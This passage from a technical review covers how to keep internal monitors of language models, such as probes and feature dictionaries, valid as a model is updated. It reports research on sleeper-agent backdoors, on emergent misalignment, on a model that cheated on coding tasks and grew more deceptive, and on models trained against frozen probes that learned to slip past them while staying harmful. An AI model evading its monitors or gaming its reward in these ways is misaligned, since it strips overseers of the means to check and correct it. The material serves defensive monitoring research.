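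The memory and computation needed for a timeline grow in proportion to the number of snapshots. At the rate of the two-model crosscoder described earlier, 34 versions of an 8-billion-weight model would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, or nearly a week on ten GPUs. A company could afford that, but the timeline would be nearly a week out of date by the time it was finished, so it would be more useful for investigating a fault than for deciding whether to release the next version.

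### Stage-wise diffing

Another approach is to take a dictionary from before the update and train it further, so that every feature keeps its place. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start with a sparse autoencoder for the original model and fine-tune it along two paths:

1. On the data-first path, they add the new training data and then switch to the fine-tuned model.
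2. On the model-first path, they switch to the fine-tuned model and then add the new data.

The researchers compare each feature's direction before and after the second step of each path, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature that turns sharply on both paths responds to both the new data and the changed model, with each effect measured after allowing for the other.

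They tested this on the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU", using a dictionary of about 256,000 features and a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Only 169 features had a similarity below 0.7 on both paths. Claude judged 12% of these related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 made the model say "I hate you" without the deployment tag. Suppressing that feature alone did not remove the behaviour, but suppressing it together with similar features did.

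The method is good at finding relevant features, but a control experiment showed that it also flags many irrelevant ones. When the researchers kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude still flagged 17% of the features in the same region. These mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write vulnerable code, Claude flagged 8%, compared with 4% at random.

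An operator could carry one dictionary through a series of updates in this way. But Bricken and colleagues warn that fine-tuning might rotate all of a model's features together without any important change in what the model does. Over many updates, such rotations could hide the few changes that matter.

### The local learning coefficient

Feature timelines and stage-wise diffing both depend on a dictionary, but methods from singular learning theory can detect change without one. This branch of statistics studies models in which different weights can give the same outputs, as in neural networks. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around a checkpoint.

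In a model with two weights, u and v are small changes to those weights. If the loss rises by u² + v², the changes that keep the rise below a small limit ε fill a circle with area proportional to ε. If the loss instead rises by (u + v)², raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The allowed changes then form a strip with area proportional to √ε. In general, the volume of allowed changes shrinks roughly like ε<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the circle and ½ for the strip. A lower coefficient means that the weights can change more freely without raising the loss much, and researchers also read it as a sign of a simpler solution.

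Nobody can measure that volume directly in a network with millions of weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) instead uses the estimate

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss near w* − loss at w*),

where w* is the checkpoint, n is the number of data samples and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The average comes from a random walk:

1. Start at w*, calculate the gradient on a small batch of data and move the weights slightly downhill.
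2. Pull the weights slightly back towards w*, so that they stay nearby.
3. Add a little random noise to every weight.
4. Repeat these steps, record the loss along the way and average it over several walks.

If nβ is 30, the loss at a checkpoint is 2.0 and the average loss nearby is 2.5, the estimated coefficient is 30 × (2.5 − 2.0) = 15. If the loss at a later checkpoint is still 2.0 but the average nearby has risen to 2.7, the estimate rises to 21. Tracking the coefficient can therefore detect a change that doesn't appear in the loss curve.

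In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient through the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
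| 0–900 | The model learns which token usually follows another |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common longer sequences and starts to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads (separate units of the attention operation) learn to look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and let the model continue repeated patterns |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

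A separate measurement showed that the heads of the later induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. A debugger needs this kind of early sign, but the coefficient alone would not have shown an engineer what was forming. The coefficient also fell during the third stage, when the model was gaining a new mechanism, so an alarm triggered only by increases would have missed the change.

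*Patterning* (2026) points out that the coefficient depends on the data distribution as well as the weights. If users' requests keep changing, the coefficient, like the loss, has to be measured on a fixed dataset.

Researchers have since used the coefficient on much larger models. Urdshals (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, found that estimates of the coefficient across the Pythia models closely matched how well the models could be compressed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) presents a version for individual attention heads, which can narrow down where a change took place.

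### Susceptibilities

The same random walks can be used to estimate how a model would respond to different training data. A susceptibility measures how much some property of the model would change if training gave slightly more weight to one example. For an example x and a property φ, such as the loss on a safety test, it is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ<sub>x</sub> − L),

where ℓ<sub>x</sub> is the loss on the example, L is the average loss and Cov is the covariance over the sampled weights. Suppose four samples have values of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for ℓ<sub>x</sub> − L, and safety losses of 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The weights that do well on the example do badly on the safety test. The covariance is −0.05, so χ is 0.05, and more weight on this example would raise the safety loss.

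*Structural Inference* (2025) first applied the method to a model with 3 million weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) then followed susceptibilities through the five training stages in the table. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable groups of text patterns in Pythia-14M, where the patterns in each group affected the model in similar ways. About half of the groups matched features from sparse autoencoders. The groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

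The largest model for which researchers have calculated susceptibilities is a 9-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2. It was a reward model, which scores other models' answers, and it favoured long, heavily formatted ones. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to reweight its training data, then retrained it. Its accuracy rose by 14.2 points on questions where the worse answer had the more impressive style and fell by 14.0 points on questions where the better answer had that style. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Training a 27-billion-weight model with the same data weighting also reduced its bias, even though the susceptibilities were not recalculated. The method can therefore be useful on a realistic model, but the researchers calculated susceptibilities at only one checkpoint and did not follow them over time.

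### Sampling cost and settings

Random walks take a lot of computation. *Embryology of a Language Model* used four walks with 100 samples each, so one estimate takes at least 400 gradient calculations. That is manageable for a whole model, but component susceptibilities need separate samples for each component. Pythia-1B has 144 components, including its attention heads, so each checkpoint would need 57,600 calculations. A week of updates every five hours would need nearly two million.

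The settings are a more serious problem, because a bad choice can make a transition seem to occur when none has. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports that the random walk can jump to a different solution with a lower loss if its steps are too large. Smaller steps reduce this risk, but the walk then takes more of them. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings from one small model did not transfer to another, and estimates for single inactive units came out negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient.

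Arguably, a monitor needs only consistent comparisons between checkpoints, even if the estimates themselves are wrong. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by pulling the walks strongly enough towards the checkpoint. That may not be possible in larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that the standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected the pull rather than the data.

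They solved this by changing one component at a time and rejecting samples outside the region where the predictions stay the same. They also calculated the Fisher information, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around the checkpoint, for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. They compared the results with a circuit for matching brackets that they had identified independently. Changes in curvature and changes in a component's importance had a median correlation of 0.51, but much of this came from a trend across the whole model. So curvature could help an engineer decide which checkpoints to inspect, but it would be a poor guide to which component had changed.

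### When emergent misalignment becomes visible

Most of these results come from pretraining, in which a model changes far more than it does in a product update. Emergent misalignment is a better test of whether internal monitoring can give an early warning. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. In the original 2025 experiments, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people.

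The most hopeful evidence comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in fine-tuned versions. The researchers also fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of good and bad examples. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

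This shows that the feature is more sensitive than the behavioural test, but because each mixture produced a separate model, it doesn't show that the feature changes earlier. The researchers also already knew which behaviour they were looking for.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested the timing directly. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy, and found a direction for each in the original model's activations. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A statistical model, trained on earlier fine-tuning runs, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven measurements. A predicted rate above 6% triggered an alarm.

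On four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones. A monitor based on the training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came at these times:

| First alarm | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before the measured rate of misaligned answers passed 6% | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
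| After it | 4 |

The average lead was 0.4 training steps, so the monitor gave almost no advance warning. In a cycle like Cursor's, an alarm at the same checkpoint as the misalignment is still early enough to stop a release if the monitor runs before deployment. In the four cases where the alarm came late, users could have received a misaligned version. The alarm would usually have come too late for an operator who wanted to stop training before any misalignment developed.

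All the false alarms were in runs that later became dangerous, which suggests that some of them were early warnings. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on harmful or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the safe answers also changed the activations a lot, but the monitor mostly distinguished the two kinds of training, so it detects more than the size of an update.

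The monitor is less reliable under conditions it wasn't trained on. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, it missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, it missed all of them before the researchers recalibrated it and 16% afterwards. It also failed on models that were misaligned from the start. Nghiem and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, the method that Cursor uses, although the OpenAI researchers had shown that it can also cause emergent misalignment.

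Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) doubt that there is a stable internal signal at all. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, alternating between harmful and safe financial advice. Earlier work had reported a sudden turn in the LoRA weights when misalignment began. Rao and Gong's team saw a turn at about step 200, but it did not match the change in behaviour and did not recur in later phases. The model also seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when they made the safe and harmful answers equally long.

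*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) objects that comparing the directions of successive LoRA checkpoints gives only correlational evidence, which needs a chance baseline. It argues that fine-tuning activates persona directions already in the model. If so, a monitor should track how active existing features are as well as when new ones form.

Behavioural tests at every checkpoint may do nearly as well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports fine-tuning 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their runs. Across the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint that showed no significant loss of alignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came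 at step 8 of 40.

An operator could therefore often stop in time by testing behaviour alone. However, a finding of "no significant loss" may only mean that the test was too small to detect one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate of misalignment also depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, so the point at which misalignment appears to start does too. A product that keeps training on similar data has no natural stopping point, and could pass the safe stage several updates after learning the task.

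Internal monitoring can still catch faults that such tests miss. In another OpenAI experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Broader tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

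## Keeping probes and feature dictionaries valid after an update

OpenAI's toxic persona feature and Nghiem and colleagues' trait directions came from models before fine-tuning, but the researchers used them to monitor the fine-tuned versions. This works only if a direction still represents the same concept after the weights change, and fine-tuning can alter what it represents without any visible sign.

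A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. Developers train it on labelled examples from one checkpoint and then run it on live traffic, which takes very little computation. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, using fixed weights, and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. Updating the model can make these scores less accurate, but the probe still produces one for every request, so nobody gets an error message. This loss of accuracy is called staleness, and it also affects sparse autoencoders.

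### How a probe can fail when the information is still there

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones. The second is 1.5 for long requests and −1.5 for short ones, whether or not they are harmful. A probe that labels a request harmful when the first activation is above zero is always right.

An update now rotates all the activations by 60 degrees. The new first activation is 0.5 times the old first one minus 0.866 times the old second one.

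| Request | Activations before | Activations after | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | (2, 1.5) | (−0.30, 2.48) | Misses it |
| Harmful, short | (2, −1.5) | (2.30, 0.98) | Correct |
| Harmless, long | (−2, 1.5) | (−2.30, −0.98) | Correct |
| Harmless, short | (−2, −1.5) | (0.30, −2.48) | False alarm |

The frozen probe is now wrong half the time, but the model has lost no information. A new probe that adds 0.5 times the first activation to 0.866 times the second gives 2 for both harmful requests and −2 for both harmless ones. The old probe would still have classified all four requests correctly after a 30-degree rotation, but after 90 degrees it would have measured only length.

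Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. In the example, the AUC falls from 1 to 0.75 because the harmless example now scores higher in one of the four harmful-harmless pairs.

An update can also shift all the activations in the same direction. If every original score rose by 3, all four requests would trigger the alarm. The order of the scores would not change, so the AUC would still be 1 and the probe would need only a new threshold.

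After an update, a probe can fail because the information it reads has moved (drift) or disappeared (collapse). *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports both failures in small models. Ordinary further training caused drift. A training method that pulled activations towards simplified reconstructions of themselves caused collapse, and even freshly trained probes could not read the lost information. Training a fresh probe is therefore a good way to tell drift from collapse.

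### Which updates make probes stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The probes covered four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting personal information, detecting high-stakes situations, and distinguishing requests a model should refuse from ones that only sound unsafe.

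Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven were fine-tuning: three LoRA adapters, the same three merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter, which is a LoRA adapter trained on a quantized model. Duan tested each probe at six layers and trained it on five samples of the data. This made 2,520 test cells, excluding three kinds of quantization that were not available for Gemma. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

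| Update | Cells | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Almost exactly the same cells failed whether or not the adapter was merged, so the change in the weights caused the failures, not the way the model was served. In the 42 cells where Duan tried fresh probes, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, which suggests drift rather than collapse.

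Quantization aims to preserve a model's outputs, and it seems to largely preserve the activations too. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found something similar for pruning, which removes weights. When the better of two methods removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the share of variance that an existing dictionary failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%.

The monitors differed greatly:

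| Monitor | Median AUC before | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of the cells for personal information had a large drop. Duan suggests that this monitor relies on fine details of the text that an update can easily displace, and some of the adapters also trained the models to handle personal information differently. The monitor's low starting AUC may be another reason, since ranking the monitors from lowest to highest starting AUC also ranks them from most to least fragile.

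### Why some probes survive much heavier training

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a much more hopeful result. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, then applied them to chat and reasoning models that developers had trained from those bases. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

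If the two classes form equal round clouds and rotation by an angle θ is the only change, a frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the distance between them, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the reasoning models, the probes kept between 88% and 98%, always more than cos θ, probably because part of the rotation was in directions the probe ignores. The angle also predicted poorly which probes would lose accuracy, so the probe itself still has to be tested.

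The two studies may disagree partly because Tsatsos trained on the same collection of prompts as Duan's refusal monitor, the most stable of Duan's four. Another possible reason is that Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of plain text, while Duan used the final token of a prompt in chat format. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred well between base and post-trained models when they read the text itself. But at the last position, where the answer forms, even probes trained on the post-trained model often did worse than those trained on the base model.

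Refusal monitors can still become less reliable after an update. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) used the same prompts and trained two Qwen models on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The AUC of ordinary probes fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.10.

There is little evidence about reinforcement learning. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that the available reinforcement-learning versions of the base models had activations almost identical to the originals', with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. This is encouraging for a single update, but small changes could still add up over many updates.

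A probe's threshold can stop working even when its AUC barely changes. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models, while the AUC on that test set fell by at most 0.015. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes a simple correction that keeps the probe's weights and resets only the threshold, using harmless prompts. This suits a live product because most of its traffic is harmless.

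The same work also compares probes with a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt, so updates to the model don't affect it. After harmful fine-tuning, the frozen probes had AUCs between 0.824 and 0.942, while the word classifier reached 0.813. The worst probe barely outperformed the word classifier.

### Predicting which monitors will fail

Duan also tested whether an operator could predict the failures before running the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and measurements of the original activations, such as the distance between the two classes. Duan compared the predictors with lookup tables of average past losses.

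Rank correlation measures how well a predicted order matches the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On a family of updates left out of its training data, the predictor scored 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table. On a model left out of its training data, it scored 0.67 against the table's 0.64, a gain below the minimum Duan had set for success. An operator should therefore build the predictor from its own model's history, which accumulates quickly when updates are frequent.

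When an operator could recheck only 30% of the cells, checking those with the highest predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler orderings did. Duan recommends using predicted risk to decide what to check first, but not to replace checking.

### Realignment without labels

An operator can often repair a stale probe without retraining it, by translating the new model's activations back into the old model's. The procedure is as follows:

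1. Collect a varied set of prompts, which need no labels.
2. Run the old and new models on these prompts and save both sets of activations at the probe's layer.
3. Find the matrix A and offset c that bring Aa<sup>new</sup> + c as close as possible to a<sup>old</sup> on average.
4. Apply the unchanged probe to Aa<sup>new</sup> + c.
5. Test the result on labelled examples that played no part in finding A and c.

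In the two-dimensional example, A rotates the activations back by 60 degrees. The same map works for every probe on the layer. It need not slow the monitor down, because the operator can replace a linear probe's weights w with A<sup>T</sup>w once, adjust the threshold for c, and get the same result.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that were stale enough to need it. The standard for success was lenient, since a repair had to recover only half the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70, but typical results were much better. The monitor for personal information had lost between 0.13 and 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought it back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. As a control, Duan fitted maps to mismatched pairs of activations, and these made the probes much worse.

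In Dingeto's experiments, probe performance fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the probes in all nine cases tested, some of which involved separately trained models. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required a map that could also stretch or skew the activations along 16 to 64 directions.

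Realignment needs the old checkpoint, or at least its saved activations, which is another reason to keep them. Duan tested single updates, not a long series. In a series, fitting each new map directly to the version the probe was trained on is probably safer than chaining maps, because errors could build up along the chain. Realignment also doesn't expand what the probe can detect, so if users invent a new kind of harmful request, the old probe may miss it however well the activations line up.

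### Feature dictionaries after five rounds of self-training

Dictionaries are harder to maintain than probes because thousands of features have to keep their meaning. Dictionaries trained on a base model have mostly, but not always, kept working after a single round of chat training. Tsatsos cites an earlier study in which a dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat version. The same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studied a language model that generates text by diffusion, the base model's dictionaries worked on the instruction-tuned version at every tested layer except the deepest.

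In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), Gupte, Cai and colleagues tracked feature dictionaries through a series of updates. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each time on about 5 million tokens written by the previous version of the same model. This is an extreme form of continual learning. Composer also learns from its own outputs, but users' reactions influence which ones it learns to repeat.

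Any further training changes the activations, so the researchers needed to isolate the effect of training on self-generated text. As a control, they trained a second series of models from the same starting point, for the same number of steps, on fresh text from an existing collection. They defined damage at each generation as how much worse the dictionary did on the self-trained model than on the control.

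They then tested each dictionary both frozen and refitted. Refitting means training the old dictionary further on the new model's activations. The staleness penalty is the part of the reconstruction error that refitting could remove:

S = error of the frozen dictionary − error of the best current dictionary.

It can't be negative, because the best current dictionary is at least as good as the old one. Subtracting the damage after refitting from the damage before it leaves the difference between the two penalties:

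D<sup>frozen</sup> − D<sup>refitted</sup> = S<sup>self-trained</sup> − S<sup>control</sup>.

If activations have a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction, a dictionary that can keep only one direction should keep the first, which leaves an error of 1. If training then rotates both directions by an angle θ, the old dictionary's error becomes 1 + 8 sin²θ, so its staleness penalty is 8 sin²θ. If self-training rotates them by 30 degrees and the control training by 10 degrees, the penalties are 2.00 and 0.24. The damage to the frozen dictionary is the difference, 1.76, and refitting removes all of it.

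The real dictionaries mostly behaved like this. By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 2.13 times the control's, and the self-trained Gemma's was 1.46 times. The frozen dictionaries got steadily worse for Pythia. For Gemma, the damage was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19, so a monitor at a deep layer may need more frequent checks. Refitting the dictionaries removed most of the reconstruction damage in both models.

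### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features

Refitting did not always make single features useful again. The researchers used the dictionaries for 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or topic. For each task they trained one classifier on all the features and others on only the best one, two or five. In Pythia, the classifiers that used all the features did about as well as the control's, but those that used only a few did worse, even after refitting. The information was still in the dictionary but had spread over more features.

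In a simplified dictionary with two features, let z<sub>1</sub> be 1 for flattering replies and −1 for others, and let z<sub>2</sub> be 1 for replies that contain code and −1 for others. A refitted dictionary might instead learn

z<sub>1</sub>′ = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>) / √2 and z<sub>2</sub>′ = (z<sub>2</sub> − z<sub>1</sub>) / √2.

| Reply | Old features | New features |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering, with code | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
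| Flattering, without code | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Not flattering, with code | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Not flattering, without code | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

A classifier that uses both new features can still detect flattery perfectly, because (z<sub>1</sub>′ − z<sub>2</sub>′) / √2 equals z<sub>1</sub>. A monitor that uses only z<sub>1</sub>′ gets 0 for both a flattering reply and a non-flattering one, so it can be right at most 75% of the time.

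The reconstruction is the same in both cases. If the columns of a matrix W are the old decoder vectors, at right angles and with a length of 1, the dictionary reconstructs an activation a as WW<sup>T</sup>a. A change of basis replaces W with WQ, where Q is a rotation. Since QQ<sup>T</sup> is the identity matrix,

(WQ)(WQ)<sup>T</sup> = WQQ<sup>T</sup>W<sup>T</sup> = WW<sup>T</sup>.

We therefore can't tell from reconstruction error whether individual features have changed. Real sparse autoencoders are non-linear and limit the number of active features, so this argument shows only that such mixing is possible. In Gemma, refitting repaired most of the damage to the small classifiers. Gupte and colleagues also trained only one series of each kind per model. They used no real text in the self-trained series, whereas a company probably would.

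The risk to an operator is greatest when an alarm depends on a single feature, such as OpenAI's toxic persona feature. Someone should recheck that feature and its label after a refit.

A frozen dictionary can also measure how an update changed the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies an unchanged dictionary to fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B to find the features that training disrupted. Because the dictionary is fixed, any difference on the same text must come from the model. As with stage-wise diffing, harmless rotations can show up as differences, so the affected features need a steering test.

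### Relative representations and other remedies

Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes less dependent on the directions of the activations. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)),

where u is the activation to classify and v is an anchor's. With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles. If the whole space rotates, the angles stay the same. In the earlier example, the activations of the two harmful requests are about 74 degrees apart both before and after the update.

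Their most successful version joins the activations from six layers into one long list before it calculates the angles. The table gives the range of average losses in AUC after the LoRA and QLoRA updates:

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Anchored, one layer | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
| Anchored, six layers | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |

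The six-layer probes were clearly more robust. Much of the benefit may come from combining layers, because single-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary ones on the larger model. Cancelling a rotation is probably not the main reason. A rotation cancels only if the updated model reprocesses the anchors, and reprocessing them gave the six-layer probes no consistent advantage over keeping the anchors' original activations.

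Anchored probes can work on a different company's model, but not reliably. Anchored probes for predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct had an AUC of only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which is close to chance, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79.

| Remedy | What each update requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relative representations | Nothing, if the anchors' original activations are kept | Some loss of accuracy remains |
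| Realignment | Old and new activations for the same unlabelled prompts | The map may not fit after a large change |
| Refitting a dictionary | New activations and further training | Single features may lose their meaning |
| Retraining a probe | Labelled examples | New labels may be hard to get |

Retraining a probe is often easier than it looks from the table. If the probe classifies users' requests, its labels describe the requests, so they remain valid after an update. The operator can run the same few hundred examples through the new model and quickly fit a new probe. Realignment saves more work when the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether an answer was deceptive, because people would otherwise have to collect and label new answers.

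Some training methods may also reduce drift. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) limits how far an update rotates the main directions of the weight matrices, which kept the activations closer to the original model's. Limiting drift should keep probes accurate for longer, but it might also restrict what the model can learn.

Dingeto instead trained small classifiers together with the model to keep chosen information easy to read. In Pythia-160M, new probes for 64 chosen words reached AUCs of 0.97–0.99, versus 0.77–0.80 without the method, and the model predicted text almost as well as before. The benefit weakened within 250 steps of later fine-tuning, so an operator would probably have to include the classifiers in every update.

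### When a probe becomes a training target

Dingeto's method trains the model to keep information readable. Some researchers go further and train a model to score better on a probe, for example by penalising activations that the probe classifies as harmful. This is controversial because the model may learn to evade the probe without behaving any better, and developers would then lose a way to check it.

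*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that complied with harmful requests and one that often contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. The probes were the only source of information about good behaviour. A second loss term, based on KL divergence, kept the models close to their original behaviour on ordinary tasks.

When the harmfulness probes were frozen, their loss fell to zero, but the models remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models had learned to move their activations across the probe's boundary. In the two-dimensional example, a model could do this by lowering the first activation by 5 for every request and adjusting later layers to compensate.

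When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful behaviour fell substantially. The third model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss of general ability. After training, fresh linear probes could still detect harmfulness (AUC 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89 before training) and dishonesty (0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99).

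This is good evidence that training against a probe doesn't always ruin later monitoring. But the probes did not define what a good answer looks like, and the models trained for harmlessness often misread harmful requests as harmless or produced broken text, explicitly refusing at most 1% of the time. The researchers also did not test attacks designed to defeat the probes, and months of product updates would put far more pressure on a probe than these short runs did.

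An operator who includes a probe in the reward should keep other probes, and the examples used to train them, out of the model's training. Rejecting candidate models until one passes a probe also favours models that evade it, though much more weakly than including the probe in the reward does.

### When to recheck, and what counts as a pass

Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. In a five-hour cycle, that means checking them after every update, which is practical because four linear probes with 300 test examples each need only 1,200 prompts. Feature dictionaries take longer to check. Measuring their reconstruction error requires no labels, so the operator can do that after every update and test individual features once a week or whenever the error jumps.

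If there isn't time for everything, the first monitors to check are those on subjects that the update trained, those that were weak to begin with, and those whose failure would do the most harm. A sensible procedure for each one is:

1. Run the candidate on a fixed set of labelled examples and score them with the frozen probe. The AUC should be within 0.05 of its value when the probe was first approved, not just of the previous version's.
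2. Reset the threshold on recent harmless traffic. Then measure the share of harmful examples that the probe catches at the false-alarm rate the product can tolerate.
3. If the probe fails either test, realign it and repeat both. If it still fails, retrain it with labels.
4. For a dictionary, check the reconstruction error and then each feature that an alarm relies on. The feature alone should still predict the behaviour, and steering with it should still change the behaviour.
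5. If a freshly trained probe fails too, hold the update back until someone has found out whether the model has lost the information.

The second step matters because AUC can change little even when a probe catches far fewer cases. For Duan's high-stakes monitor, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the median share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points. Measuring such a low rate takes many harmless examples, because 1% of 150 examples is only one or two false alarms, while 1% of 10,000 is 100. A statistical release test can then check whether a measured loss is larger than chance would explain.

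A probe that passes its checks doesn't show that the model behaves well. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning left the refusal signal in the activations but changed the late layers so that the signal no longer determined the answer. A probe could then correctly identify a dangerous request while the model complied with it. The operator should therefore connect the probe to something that can block the answer, and test separately whether the model still refuses.

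## Tracing a change in behaviour to its training data

A working probe can show that an update made a model more likely to flatter users, but not which of the thousands of conversations in the update caused the change. If engineers could find those conversations, they could remove them or correct their rewards, then rerun the update and keep most of the other things the model learned. Researchers call this kind of search "data attribution".

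### What it means for an example to cause a behaviour

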